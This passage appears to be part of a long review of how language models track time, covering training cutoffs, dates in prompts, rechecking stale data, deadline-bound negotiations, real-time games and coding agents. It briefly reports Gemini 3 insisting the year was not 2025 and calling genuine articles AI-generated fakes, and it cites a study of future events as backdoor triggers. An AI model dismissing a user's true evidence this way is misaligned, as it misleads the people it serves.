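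A model may not use a date that researchers can extract from its internal activity. In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) tested whether models use their representations of weekdays and months. They found that some models represent the days of the week as points on a circle. Moving a model's activity to a different point on the circle tended to change its answer to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

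*Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price, Panickssery et al., 2024) used a model's internal activity to separate headlines about events before its training cutoff from headlines about later events, with 90% accuracy. An unfamiliar headline can therefore be a clue that the present is later than the cutoff, but it doesn't show how much later.

Facts that change are harder to learn than fixed dates. A model might read in one article that LeBron James plays for the Cavaliers and in another that he plays for the Lakers, with no sign that the two were true in different years. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2022), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, warn that the model may average over such reports and have low confidence in every correct answer.

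Their remedy was to put the year in front of each training sentence, as in "year: 2014". These sentences came from news articles published from 2010 to 2018, and the models were trained to fill in names and dates that had been hidden. To test the models, they built a set of questions whose answers change over time, such as which club Cristiano Ronaldo plays for (Real Madrid in 2012 and Juventus in 2019). Answers were scored out of 100 by how much their words overlapped with those of the right answer.

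| Training method | Questions about 2010–18 | Questions about 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no years | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| Nine models, one for each year | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| One model, with the year in front | 29.6 | 22.2 |

These gains are modest, and the smallest model tested did not benefit from the years. Dated training also made the models less certain about later years on a set of handwritten questions, and their certainty fell fastest for facts that change often. The capital of Alaska, for example, will probably be the same in twenty years, but its governor is nearly impossible to predict. Dated training also made the models easier to update. Adding new articles to a dated model took a thirtieth of the training steps needed to start again, with similar results.

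In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) later tested how models answer questions that don't specify a year. Llama 2 models with training text reaching into 2022 mostly gave answers from earlier years, such as 2019. Further training on questions with up-to-date answers shifted their answers towards 2022 and improved their scores for that year by up to 62%. This training improves the year a model assumes by default, but that year still doesn't advance as the model ages.

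Dhingra and colleagues gave the model the year in their tests. Training on dated text lets a model use the current date well, but someone still has to provide that date.

### The professor who knows when the meeting starts

An example in the philosopher John Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979) explains why a model can't get the current date from even a complete timeline. A professor wants to be on time for a meeting and knows that it starts at noon. At noon he is still sitting in his office. Suddenly he gets up and goes. He has come to believe that the meeting starts *now*, though he has learned nothing new about when it is scheduled.

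To stand up at one moment and not at another, he needs a belief that changes as time passes, such as "it is noon now". Knowing the date of the meeting, the room and the names of everyone attending wouldn't be enough, because those facts are as true at nine o'clock as at noon, and a belief that stays the same all morning can't explain why he stands up when he does.

An ordinary language model's parameters stay fixed after training, so, like the professor's knowledge of the schedule, they are the same on every day that people use the model. The words "now" and "today" appear throughout its training text, but each refers to the day somebody wrote it. The model can learn from this text when past events happened, but not the date on which someone is using it.

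In *The Inessential Indexical*, Cappelen and Dever (2013) doubt that "now" is special and argue that Perry's cases are examples of a more general puzzle. Someone who wants to meet Superman may ignore Clark Kent because they don't know that the two are the same man. On this view, the professor has failed in the same way to connect two ways of thinking about one time. The disagreement makes little difference to a chatbot's design, since on either view the chatbot's dated facts don't connect any date to the present.

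### Guessing the date from the training cutoff

A model with no clock can still estimate the date if it has some idea of how people use such models. Suppose a company releases a model 6 months after its training cutoff, and people use it evenly for the next 18 months. Questions then arrive between 6 and 24 months after the cutoff, and the average gap is

$$6 + \frac{18}{2} = 15 \text{ months}$$

If the cutoff was the end of December 2024, people use the model from July 2025 to December 2026, and its best single estimate of the date is about the start of April 2026.

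That estimate is good enough for some questions. If a user asks what year it is, the model should answer 2026, which is right for 12 of the 18 months. Answering 2024, as though no time had passed since the cutoff, is never right. The estimate is also enough to establish that a passport that expired in March 2025 is no longer valid and that one expiring in 2030 still is. For a passport that expires at the start of April 2026, the estimate is no better than a random guess.

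The estimate is almost useless for the exact date, because any one guess is right on only one day in about 550. By the measure used for the shop's opening hours, knowing the date therefore improves accuracy by 33 percentage points on the question about the year and by nearly 100 on the question about the day. The estimate also gives no information about the hour or how long Husk has been running.

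The 15-month estimate depends on the assumptions about use. If the number of questions grew steadily from zero over the 18 months, the average gap would be 18 months. Companies may also keep a model in service for longer. In April 2026, Willison (2026) noted that ChatGPT's voice mode gave its cutoff as April 2024. If that was correct, the gap was already 24 months, and adding 15 months to the cutoff would have given July 2025, nine months too early. OpenAI has scheduled that generation of voice mode for retirement in December 2026. If it is still running the same model then, the gap will have reached 32 months.

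### The model that rejected 2025

A model that assumes no time has passed since its training cutoff may reject correct evidence of the date, which can be worse than guessing the date wrong. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described an extreme case on X in November 2025, after trying Google's Gemini 3 shortly before its release. The model denied that the year was 2025. When Karpathy showed it articles and images from that year, it called them fakes and pointed to supposed signs that AI had generated them. He later realised that he had forgotten to turn on its web search tool. Once he turned it on, the model searched the internet and accepted the date.

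People can only use a finished model after its training data ends, so the present is always later than the cutoff. On the assumptions above, a user who says that a year has passed since then is describing the normal situation. Some suspicion is still reasonable, because users do make false claims and send fake pictures, and a claim that twenty years have passed deserves more doubt.

A model can also accept false information about time too readily. One model usually acted on the false elapsed times that Siavoshian and colleagues gave it. This is a reason for the surrounding software to supply the date, rather than leaving the model to depend on the user.

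### Dates in prompts, clock tools and schedulers

Developers usually supply the date in the system prompt, a text they place before the conversation. The prompt that the AI company Anthropic published for its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 had a slot for the current date. It also gave April 2024 as the time of the model's last knowledge update, and instructed the model to answer as a well-informed person from that month would if they were talking to someone on the current date. With both dates, the model can calculate the time since its last update instead of estimating it.

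A date in the prompt doesn't necessarily include the hour. In November 2025, a journalist quoted in Briefly's *Why can't ChatGPT tell time?* asked ChatGPT for the time. It answered that it couldn't access a clock on the user's device but knew the date "according to my system".

Even the date depends on where the user is. If the software always wrote the date in UTC, the world's reference time, a user in Los Angeles would get tomorrow's date from 4 p.m. until midnight in winter, when the city is eight hours behind UTC. OpenAI avoids this in voice conversations by using the time zone of the user's device to interpret words such as "today". The software also has to keep the date current. If it writes the date only when a conversation begins, someone who returns to the conversation two days later will get answers based on the old date.

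A clock tool is a function that the model can call to get the current time. One call is enough for the date and the hour, but measuring an interval takes two. If the model calls the clock only when Husk comes back, it has his finishing time but not his starting time. It has to recognise at the start that it will need a reading. Software that timestamps every message removes this difficulty. The model needs further judgement to decide whether an earlier result is still good and to estimate how long its own work takes.

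A kitchen timer also has to alert the cook when time is up, which a language model can't do by itself because it runs only when software calls it. A ChatGPT user complained about this in a forum post, *Timer Simulation and Expectation alignment*. ChatGPT could log a future time and check it when prompted, but people who ask for a timer expect an alert. If an egg is due out of the pan at 8:07 and the cook next writes at 8:30, the model can only calculate that the egg is 23 minutes overdue.

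A scheduler solves this by starting the model at a chosen time. OpenAI lets people without a subscription keep up to three scheduled tasks in ChatGPT, which can run once or up to once a day within a flexible window. The flexible window works for a morning news summary but not for timing an egg. Subscribers can also have a task start when an email arrives, which requires no clock because the email triggers the task. In October 2026, OpenAI began letting some of its always-on agents text their users unprompted, so at least part of ChatGPT can now reach someone who isn't in a conversation with it.

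| Method | When past events happened | Today's date | Measuring an interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on dated text | Yes, up to the cutoff | No | No |
| Date in the system prompt | No | Yes, if the software keeps it current | In whole days, if an earlier date is also available |
| Clock tool | No | Yes, when the model calls it | Yes, with a reading at each end |
| Scheduler | No | Only if it also passes on the date | No, but it can start the model when a set interval ends |

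Timing Husk's mile would take very little of this. Ordinary software could record when he set off and when he returned, subtract one time from the other and give the model the result to read out. The model would need to recognise from his speech when the run begins and ends. That seems to be the only step that requires the kind of intelligence Altman meant when he said that OpenAI would "add the intelligence into the voice models".

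## Assistants that must decide whether old information still holds

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether a flight has seats left. The assistant checks the airline's booking system and reports that there are four. Later the user writes, "Good, is there room for two of us?" The assistant can answer from the earlier result, which is still in the conversation, or check the system again. If the old result is out of date, the user may plan a trip around seats that have already been sold. If only five seconds have passed, a second check makes the user wait for an answer the assistant already had.

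### When checking again pays

A simple model treats changes as arriving at random at an average rate *r*, with the same chance of a change in every minute. The chance of at least one change within time *t* is then

$$P(t) = 1 - e^{-rt}$$

Let *c* be the cost of a check and *L* the cost of giving a wrong answer. Checking pays when *P(t)* × *L* is greater than *c*, which happens once

$$t > -\frac{1}{r}\,\ln\left(1 - \frac{c}{L}\right)$$

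If the seats change once every ten minutes on average and an error is ten times as bad as a check, this comes to 10 × 0.105, or about one minute. The assistant should use the old result for the first minute and check after that. If an error is twice as bad as a check, it should wait about seven minutes. If an error is less bad than a check, it should never check, because *P* can't exceed 1.

The radius of the Earth practically never changes, so the assistant should never recheck it, however long the user has been away. Elapsed time is therefore useless without some idea of how fast a fact changes. The scrub jays also needed both kinds of information, since they had to learn that worms rot and peanuts don't.

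A clock is also useless for things that change very fast. Suppose users return equally often after ten seconds and after an hour, and an error again costs ten checks. The average cost per question, measured in checks, is as follows:

| Information | Always use the old result | Always check | Decide by the clock | Value of the clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius of the Earth | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Seats, changing every ten minutes | 5.07 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
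| Share price, changing every second | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The clock helps only with the seats, because only there do some gaps fall before the point where checking pays and others after it.

The model assumes that any change makes the answer wrong, but two people can still fly if the number of available seats drops from four to three. It also assumes that information changes at a constant rate. If a timetable changes every Monday morning, an hour-old copy may be out of date at noon on Monday, while a six-day-old copy may still be good on Sunday afternoon, so the assistant needs the date more than the elapsed time.

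### Measuring how fast things change

In *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026) used the same formula in FreshCache, software that stores answers a language model has composed from web pages and decides when to reuse them for similar questions. They sorted 8,072 questions into five classes, saved web pages for them, and fetched the pages again after about 1 hour, 12 hours, 24 hours and 7 days. They used the number of changed pages to estimate a half-life for each class, the time after which a page has a 50% chance of having changed.

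FreshCache's simpler version reuses an answer only while the estimated chance that it is out of date is at most 10%. The threshold would be the same if reusing an outdated answer were considered ten times as bad as making a check. This version also assumes that answers go out of date 1.5 times as fast as pages. With these two settings, it reuses an answer for at most about a tenth of the page's half-life.

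| Class of question | Half-life | Longest age for reusing an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Historical facts and definitions | 22 days | 2.2 days |
| Company and policy facts | 16 days | 1.6 days |
| Finance and news | 15 hours | 91 minutes |
| Live scores and prices | 3 hours | 18 minutes |
| Traffic and current weather | 30 seconds (assumed) | Never reused |

The half-life for historical facts is only 22 days because it measures changes to the text of web pages, not to the facts themselves. Websites constantly change their wording, menus and view counters. Mansoor and colleagues used a small language model to classify 396 cases in which a page had changed within 24 hours, and it classified only 34.3% of the changes as ones that would have made a stored answer wrong. Software that relies on rates of page change therefore checks more often than it needs to.

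The constant rate also causes some error. When the researchers estimated the half-lives from the first hour's changes and tested them at 24 hours, 3.3% of the reused results depended on pages that had changed. They attribute this to using a single rate for both quick changes and slow drift. A small neural network that also considered the website and the type of answer reduced the figure to 0.1%, but it reused far fewer results on two outside sets of questions. The researchers recommend the simpler version for unfamiliar questions.

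### What people would do, and what language models do

A general-purpose assistant has to estimate from general knowledge how quickly many kinds of information go out of date, because nobody has measured their half-lives. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng and colleagues built a benchmark called TicToc to compare this judgement with people's. It has 1,864 conversations across 76 scenarios, which range from a list of United Nations members to a stock market's live orders. Each conversation ends with a question that the assistant could answer from an earlier result or by calling a tool again.

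The researchers made three versions of each conversation, identical except for the time gap before the last message. They chose longer gaps for information that changes more slowly.

| How fast the information changes | Short gap (average) | Medium gap (average) | Long gap (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (29 scenarios) | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| Moderately (25 scenarios) | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
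| Fast (22 scenarios) | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

At least five people rated each version from 0 (answer directly) to 3 (call the tool). The researchers told them to consider the elapsed time and how fast the information changes (*t* and *r* in the formula), but didn't specify how serious a mistake would be. They kept the 1,112 versions with an average rating above 2.5, where people wanted a check, and the 1,904 with an average below 0.5, where people didn't. (The paper's text swaps the two cut-offs, but the scale shows which is which.) They dropped the other 2,576 versions as too uncertain, so the test contains no borderline cases.

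The main score, the normalised alignment rate, is the average of how often a model checks when people wanted a check and how often it answers directly when they didn't. A model that always checks gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing at random.

Without timestamps, the best of the 18 models scored just above 55%. With a timestamp on every message, none reached 65%. Stating the elapsed time directly, as in "2 minutes passed", removed the need to subtract one time from another, but most models didn't improve, and a few gained between 1 and 4 percentage points.

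So arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle. With timestamps, most models called tools more often whether or not people wanted a check, so they became more cautious but not much better at telling when a check was wanted. They also checked more in longer conversations, even among conversations with similar time gaps. The paper suggests that the models may treat the number of turns as a sign of how much time has passed. Several models could write out their reasoning before answering, but this reasoning mentioned a timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases and barely improved the score.

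A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. A longer prompt with two worked examples substantially helped OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, but did little for most of the other models. In one example, soil that was wet five minutes ago will still be wet, but soil last checked four days ago needs to be checked again.

Further training worked much better. The researchers trained five smaller models on 50 of the scenarios, using a method that makes the response people preferred more likely than the one they rejected. All five improved greatly on the other 26 scenarios. This suggests that models can learn the judgement, but both groups of scenarios used the same typical gaps, so some of the improvement may come from learning those. The scores of the models without this training are also weak evidence about current systems, since o3 and o4-mini date from 2025.

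### When the limit is already known

The judgement should be easier when the conversation shows when the information stops being useful. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, tested this with users who return to a conversation after a planned event. In one case, a user has booked a medical check-up for 6 May, with notes about fasting beforehand, and on 5 June asks how to spend the evening. The assistant only has to check whether the appointment has passed, without estimating how quickly the information goes out of date.

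The models could call a clock, and the four that showed their reasoning called it in 93.5% of cases when the prompt didn't give the date. But 42 of 92 answers written after such a call treated a past event as upcoming. In 116 of 346 responses across several versions of the test, the reasoning included the fact that the date had passed, but the model still advised the user to prepare.

Putting the current date in the prompt reduced the number of these outdated answers from 71 to 28 in 118 matched cases. When the software compared the dates itself and stated that the event had passed, the number fell from 73 to 0 in 123 cases. Stating the time gap hardly helped in TicToc, probably because the model still had to work out what three hours means for a seat or a share price, whereas "the appointment has passed" leaves much less to work out.

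Knowing the current time doesn't settle whether an appointment took place, since the user may have missed or moved it. About half of the corrected answers used wording associated with a completed event, though some of that wording was hedged. Results varied widely between models. After calling the clock, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave outdated advice in 20 of 24 cases, while the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did so in none of 21. All the conversations were artificial and in Chinese, and another language model did most of the scoring.

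Siavoshian and colleagues' ChronoState questions also state the limit and leave out only the elapsed time. A hidden channel supplies that time to the model. It converts the seconds into 31 numbers (30 from waves of different lengths and one logarithm) and uses them to scale and shift the model's internal activity at 35 points. The original model stays fixed, and the trained parts contain 0.3% of all the parameters.

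The trained language model scored 93% on standard questions, 94% on new wordings, 87% on new combinations of three or four rules, and 84% on lengths of time that weren't in the training data. It scored only 51% on questions about usage quotas alone, often choosing to keep waiting after a quota had reset. The training data had included quotas only in combination with other rules. A much simpler statistical model that received the limits as numbers scored 71% on the quota questions, so the language model hadn't fully learned the general rule of comparing elapsed time with a limit.

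The argument for a hidden channel is that it is more secure, because a user can write a false time in a message but can't write to the channel. When the text gave a wrong time and the channel gave the right one, the model chose the action that fitted the channel in 91% of cases. The channel protects the model only if the clock that feeds it is right. Every question in ChronoState also states its limit, so ChronoState doesn't test the judgement that models had difficulty with in TicToc.

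### Expiry times set by the surrounding software

An expiry time is the recheck rule worked out in advance. Someone who knows the rate of change and the two costs can calculate the one-minute limit for seats once and have ordinary software enforce it. The model then needs no information about time, as long as the software also removes the old result from the conversation or marks it as expired.

*ChurnBench* (Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick, 2026) tested this approach on simulated records of a company's software licences. Software refreshed the stored copies of each kind of record whenever they reached their expiry time, and a language model answered 180 questions from those copies. The researchers counted an answer as stale if it was wrong when given but had been right at the last refresh. They then turned off refreshing for 28 days.

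| Record | Expiry time | Stale answers with refreshing | Stale answers without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a user is active | 1 day | 0 | 15 |
| Who holds a licence | 1 day | 0 | 10 |
| Prices | 7 days | 4 | 20 |
| Contract terms | 30 days | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 4 | 45 |

Overall accuracy fell from 65% to 37% without refreshing. After one day, however, both versions gave 7 stale answers. Singh and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on the rate of change multiplied by the expiry time, which is *rt* in the recheck formula when *t* is the expiry time. Contract terms were 29 days old but caused no errors because they rarely changed, while prices caused a few errors even when refreshed weekly. The test used invented data and covered only one model and one kind of business.

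A badly chosen expiry time can cause a system to reuse many outdated results. When Mansoor and colleagues had FreshCache reuse every result until it reached its half-life, 23.1% of the reused results were out of date, compared with 3.3% for the version with the 10% limit. For a given class of question, though, the 10% limit is also a fixed expiry time, about ten times shorter for stored answers. The comparison therefore seems to show the harm of setting an expiry time too long, not a weakness of expiry times in general.

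Some information arrives with an exact expiry time, such as a download link that works for a few minutes. *ContractBench* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) required models to use such links and login codes before they expired and to copy them exactly. The best of 38 models succeeded in 77.8% of attempts. Most of the 33 tasks combined the two demands, so the score doesn't show how many failures were due to timing. As with ChronoState's simple checks, ordinary code can enforce a stated expiry time.

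### Judgements that a fixed expiry time leaves out

Expiry times work well when the makers know what kinds of information the system will store, but they are harder to set for things people mention in conversation. A user might say they are on crutches, have an urgent deadline or have just become vegetarian, and no table of half-lives covers all such facts. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark of assistants' memories, includes a prompt for a language model to estimate the latest date on which such a fact would still apply. If the user gave a duration, such as six weeks, the model calculates the end date. For other temporary conditions it has to use common sense, and for lasting ones it picks a date far in the future.

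An assistant could make this estimate when it stores the fact, using the model's knowledge of how fast things change, and leave software to track the date with an external clock. This approach fits the evidence from Su and colleagues, whose models did best when software had already compared the dates.

However, it often isn't clear how bad an error would be until the user returns. If the user is just curious about the flight, a wrong answer might be only twice as bad as an extra check, and a seven-minute-old result is good enough. If the user is about to pay for a hotel that they can't cancel, a wrong answer might be a hundred times as bad as an extra check, and the assistant should check again if the result is more than six seconds old. The software can't choose between these limits when it stores the seat count, because the user hasn't asked the question yet. The assistant has to judge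 how bad a wrong answer would be, and to act on that judgement it needs either the age of the result or a rule that turns the judgement into a time limit.

Instead of estimating whether something has changed, an assistant can rely on the source to report it. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (2026) points out that information can be fresh when an assistant makes a decision and out of date when it carries the decision out. For example, an assistant might choose a restaurant at noon for a dinner at eight, and the restaurant might announce at four that it is closing early. The paper proposes recording what each decision depends on, so that software can send later news to the decisions it affects. The assistant would then reconsider the dinner because of the announcement, regardless of how much time had passed. This works only for dependencies the assistant recorded when it decided, and it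 assumes the news is trustworthy. If the restaurant closes without telling anyone, the assistant still has to decide whether to call before dinner.

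## Negotiating and playing against a real deadline

A negotiator with a deadline uses up time by thinking and talking, whereas for an assistant deciding whether to recheck a flight, the time passes while the user is away. When an agent has five minutes left, rather than five turns, thinking longer about one argument leaves less time for the next offer. It therefore needs to track the time left and estimate how much of it the next step will use. A chess engine has a separate routine for this, but a language model in a conversation usually doesn't.

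### A job offer with a countdown

In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Temporal Awareness Failures in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of a language model negotiate a job contract, one as the hiring manager and the other as the candidate. The copies had to settle seven issues, including salary, start date and holiday, and each had a private table showing how many points the possible outcomes were worth to it. The start date was worth up to 4,000 points to the manager and 1,200 to the candidate, and holiday was the other way round, so both could gain by trading one for the other. Either could walk away and take an alternative worth 4,500 points.

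Each negotiation had a limit of 240, 300 or 360 seconds. The clock ran while the models computed, and the software deducted more time for each message, as if someone were speaking it at 150 words a minute. An average message of 93 words therefore used 37 seconds. Both agents received the total time and the speaking rate at the start. In half of the negotiations, each incoming message also began with the time left, such as "137 seconds left".

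The main tests used GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, with 100 negotiations for each combination.

| Time limit | Deals when agents had only the total time | Deals when they also had the time left |
|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | 0% | 8% |
| 300 seconds | 1% | 33% |
| 360 seconds | 11% | 56% |

The countdown changed what the agents accepted far more than what they offered. First offers had almost the same combined value with and without it, and the agents used about the same number of words. But the odds of accepting a given offer were about six times as high with the countdown, after allowing for the time limit and the offer's value.

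The speaking delay didn't cause the difference. When the researchers removed it and set a limit of 30 seconds, the countdown raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 1% to 84%. With two minutes or more, the agents always reached a deal, with or without the countdown.

### What the countdown supplied

The agents could negotiate in a few messages. When Sehgal and colleagues replaced the time limit with a limit of five to nine total messages, 98% to 100% of negotiations ended in a deal. The timed negotiations averaged about seven messages, so a shortage of messages doesn't explain why they failed. But a message limit is easier to work within, because an agent can count the messages so far and a long message counts the same as a short one.

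In another version, every incoming message began with the same text, which reminded the agents that the deadline was approaching and told them to act urgently. Because the text never changed, it didn't show how much time was left, yet the agents made even more deals than with the countdown. Some of the countdown's benefit may therefore come from pushing the agents to settle.

The researchers then tested two other explanations. The agents might have lost track of a deadline stated only once, so one version repeated the total time on every turn. They might also have been able to track the time but not tried, so another version told them to estimate the number of words so far, divide by 2.5 words per second, subtract the result from the total time and choose a strategy based on the time left. The table gives the change in the share of deals, in percentage points, compared with stating the total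 time once. The countdown has two figures because the researchers reran it alongside each version.

| Model | Total time repeated | Instruction to estimate the time | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +7 | +12 | +28 and +27 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | +4 | +34 | +21 and +22 |
| GPT-5-mini | −3 | −2 | +9 and +19 |

Repeating the total time did little, so forgetting the deadline was at most a small part of the problem.

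GPT-5.1-chat-latest did better when it estimated the time itself than when it saw a countdown, possibly because the instruction also made it connect its strategy to the time. Estimating the time didn't help GPT-5-mini. Without the speaking delay, it reached deals in 21% to 60% of negotiations when it had to estimate the time, compared with 95% to 98% when it didn't. The extra reasoning may have used up the time it was supposed to track, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

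The agents could have worked out most of the elapsed time from the conversation. Without the countdown, negotiations by GPT-5.1-chat-latest averaged 627 words, or about 250 seconds of speech, and the time limits averaged 300 seconds. The remaining time was presumably spent on computing, which the conversation didn't show. So this isn't a pure case of state aliasing, since the agents had most of the information but generally didn't use it until told to.

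An early version of the paper concluded that the models failed at tracking time, not at strategy. The revised version claims only that their adaptation to deadlines is fragile and depends on the model and on how it receives the time. The evidence supports this narrower claim, because two thirds of the main negotiations failed even with the countdown, and a lack of information about time can't explain those failures.

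The countdown produced a statistically significant gain in only five of ten model configurations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never reached a deal under any condition, so the test can't show whether time was the problem. The small model Qwen3-8B reached deals in 31% of negotiations without the countdown and 32% with it. When it reasoned before each message, it wrote about 2,500 tokens of reasoning, had time for only about two messages per negotiation, and reached deals in 0% of negotiations without the countdown and 3% with it. All of these models date from 2025, and no people took the test for comparison.

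### Using tokens to estimate seconds

Wang and colleagues are more optimistic about what models can do. Their Token-Time Hypothesis is that language models treat tokens as units of time and infer from a text's length how many seconds have passed. The models they tested could usually tell which of two replies took longer when both arrived at the same constant speed.

In a harder version of that test, the researchers added timestamps showing that the longer reply had taken *less* time, as could happen if it came from a faster computer. The right answer was the one based on the timestamps.

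| Models | Correct when timestamps fitted the lengths | Correct when timestamps contradicted the lengths | Correct when the prompt also gave token counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two small models | 77–81% | 27–48% | 13–16% |
| Two large models | 93–97% | 74–83% | 40–49% |
| Two reasoning models | 99% | 98–99% | 94–99% |

The small models often judged time by text length even when a clock contradicted it, and showing the token counts made this worse. The reasoning models almost always used the clock. Treating longer text as slower is therefore useful only if the model can stop doing so when it has better evidence.

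Wang and colleagues also tested whether models hurry when a user asks them to. They gave six models 2,017 questions, with and without a plea such as "I'm in a big hurry right now". The plea shortened answers by an average of 11% on common-sense questions, 8% on school mathematics and 6% on hard science questions, with little loss of accuracy. Wang and colleagues call this "temporal empathy", but they suggest a simpler explanation, that "quick" and "brief" have similar meanings in the training text. A model could shorten its answer for that reason without connecting the number of tokens it writes to the time they take.

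In their third experiment, BombRush, reasoning did use up time. A model had to find a hidden bomb on an 8-by-8 grid, using signals that gave its distance and direction. At each step, the software told the model how many seconds were left, and it deducted time for every token the model wrote. Two of the four models wrote less per step as time ran down. They didn't do this in an untimed version, so they weren't shortening their reasoning simply because the last steps were easier.

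But the time limit put little pressure on the models. The researchers set it at 300 seconds, enough for each model to take 20 steps of its usual length, and successful searches typically ended with more than half the time left. All four models wrote more per step on average than in the untimed version. Time mattered more when the bomb moved and the model had to give up a move to locate it. Between 10% and 30% of those searches ran out of time.

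These results are compatible with the failed negotiations, because Wang and colleagues gave their models texts to compare, a plea to hurry, or the number of seconds left. The negotiating agents without a countdown had to start estimating the time unprompted, and mostly didn't.

Even at a constant, known speed, a token count measures only the time the model spends writing. With waiting included,

$$T = vN + T_{\text{tools}} + T_{\text{user}}$$

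where *T* is the elapsed time, *N* is the number of tokens the model has written, *v* is the seconds per token, and the other two terms are the time spent waiting for tools and for the user.

In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured the time per token, *v*, at 0.0473 seconds on DeepSeek's service, and found that running time increased almost perfectly linearly with the number of tokens. At that speed, 2,000 tokens take 95 seconds. If the model also waits one minute for a search and five minutes for the user, the total is 455 seconds, and an estimate based on token count covers only about a fifth of it. Changing the hardware would also make the estimate inaccurate, because it changes *v*.

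In the negotiation, counting words worked as well as it did largely because the researchers had fixed the speaking rate and disclosed it.

### Games that don't wait

Wen and colleagues built three games that continue while a language model is still thinking. In one, the model crosses a road, as in Frogger, and a car can hit it before it chooses a move. In another, it steers a snake towards apples that soon disappear, and in the third it cooks with a partner. The game moves on after a fixed number of tokens, and if the model hasn't chosen an action by then, a default applies, such as continuing in the same direction.

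The experiment compared two kinds of agent. A reactive agent used a DeepSeek model that answers without long reasoning, so it could act on every step. A planning agent used DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which could think for several steps and then carry out a series of moves. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reactive agent's average score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder. The planning agent's average score fell from 0.92 to 0.05 as the time per step, measured in tokens, shrank from 32,000 to 4,000, because the game had changed by the time its plans were ready.

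Their solution, AgileThinker, runs both models at once. The planning model reasons without interruption. Near the end of each step, the software starts the fast model and gives it the latest game state and whatever the planning model has written so far. The fast model then chooses the move. AgileThinker scored 0.50 in the hardest games and 0.58 with the least time per step.

Wen and colleagues repeated the comparison with a real clock instead of a token count.

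| Game | Reactive agent | Planning agent | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing the road | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Snake | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| Cooking | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.89 |

Each step in this comparison lasted six minutes, so the games were very slow by human standards. The results show that the method works when thinking is slow relative to the world, but they don't show that these models could play at normal speed.

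Neither model in AgileThinker has to track time, because the software decides when the fast model starts and how many tokens it may use. The researchers had to find the best allowance by trial. It was about 5,000 of the 8,000 tokens in each step for the road-crossing game and about 2,000 for the other games.

Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, object that a fixed division of this kind can't adapt to the situation. A model has time to reason when its frog is on a safe square, but not when the frog is in front of a car. They used reinforcement learning to train a small model to decide when to stop reasoning and move. During training, the game kept running while the model reasoned, and the software inserted each new state into the reasoning as it appeared. The game started slowly and gradually sped up.

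They compared this model with one trained on games that wait and one trained to answer within a fixed number of tokens. They tested all three on a version of Frogger that none of the models had trained on, in which the frog has to cross the road and return.

| Training | Games won with 400 tokens per step | Games won with 50 tokens per step | Failures with 50 tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game waits | 49% | 0% | All from acting too late |
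| Fixed limit on reasoning | 97% | 24% | All from choosing a bad move |
| The game keeps moving and new states arrive during reasoning | 95% | 69% | 19% of games from acting too late, 12% from a bad move |

The third model had no countdown, but each new state marked the passing of another step, much as the red and yellow flashes marked the ends of an interval for the agents that copied durations. From training, it could learn roughly how much reasoning fits between two states. All of this timing was measured in tokens, so a change in the speed of token generation would change how much reasoning fits into a second. Schneider and colleagues tested only one small model in simple games, and their training method requires slowing the world down at first, which isn't possible outside a simulation.

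### Which tasks need the time left at every step

The frog needs an up-to-date view of the cars more than it needs a countdown, because their positions show whether it's safe to wait. A user in a hurry can state a time limit once, and software can convert it to a maximum answer length.

A negotiator needs to know how much time is left at every turn. The same offer may be worth refusing with 200 seconds left and accepting with 20, and the offer doesn't show how much time is left. Time also matters when the bomb moves, because a detour to locate it makes sense only if there is time to act on the result. These tasks have a fixed end, and the best action changes as the end approaches. Their steps also take varying amounts of time; if every step took the same time, counting steps would be enough.

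The harness, the software that runs the model, can easily state the time left because it has a clock and runs on every turn, but for many models that isn't enough. Part of the remaining difficulty may be converting seconds into something the model can plan with. At 37 seconds per message, 137 seconds is enough for about three more messages, and the harness could state that number instead. Sehgal and colleagues didn't test this, but their agents' near-perfect results with message limits suggest that it would help, as it did when software stated explicitly to assistants that an appointment had passed.

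A countdown also goes out of date while the model reasons. If the model receives "137 seconds left" and reasons for a minute, it will act on a figure that is a minute too high. The harness could insert updated times during the reasoning, as Schneider and colleagues did with new states of the game. Cutting the reasoning off at the limit works badly for models without suitable training. When Wen and colleagues did this to R1, it usually hadn't chosen a move by the cutoff, so it scored 0.01, compared with 0.39 for the model that answered without long reasoning.

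## Coding agents asked how long their own work takes

A developer might ask a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs code by itself, when it will have fixed a bug. The developer might also tell it to keep improving a program for two hours, or to finish a large job within an hour by dividing it among helper agents. Each request requires the agent to judge how much of its own work fits in a given time, which it can't do with a clock alone. These requests therefore test a temporal self-model more directly than any of the earlier cases.

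Coding agents draw on three abilities to estimate and control how long their work takes. Forecasting is estimating, before starting a job, how long it will take. Recall is estimating how long it took, and control is making the work last as long as it should. An agent can be good at one and bad at another.

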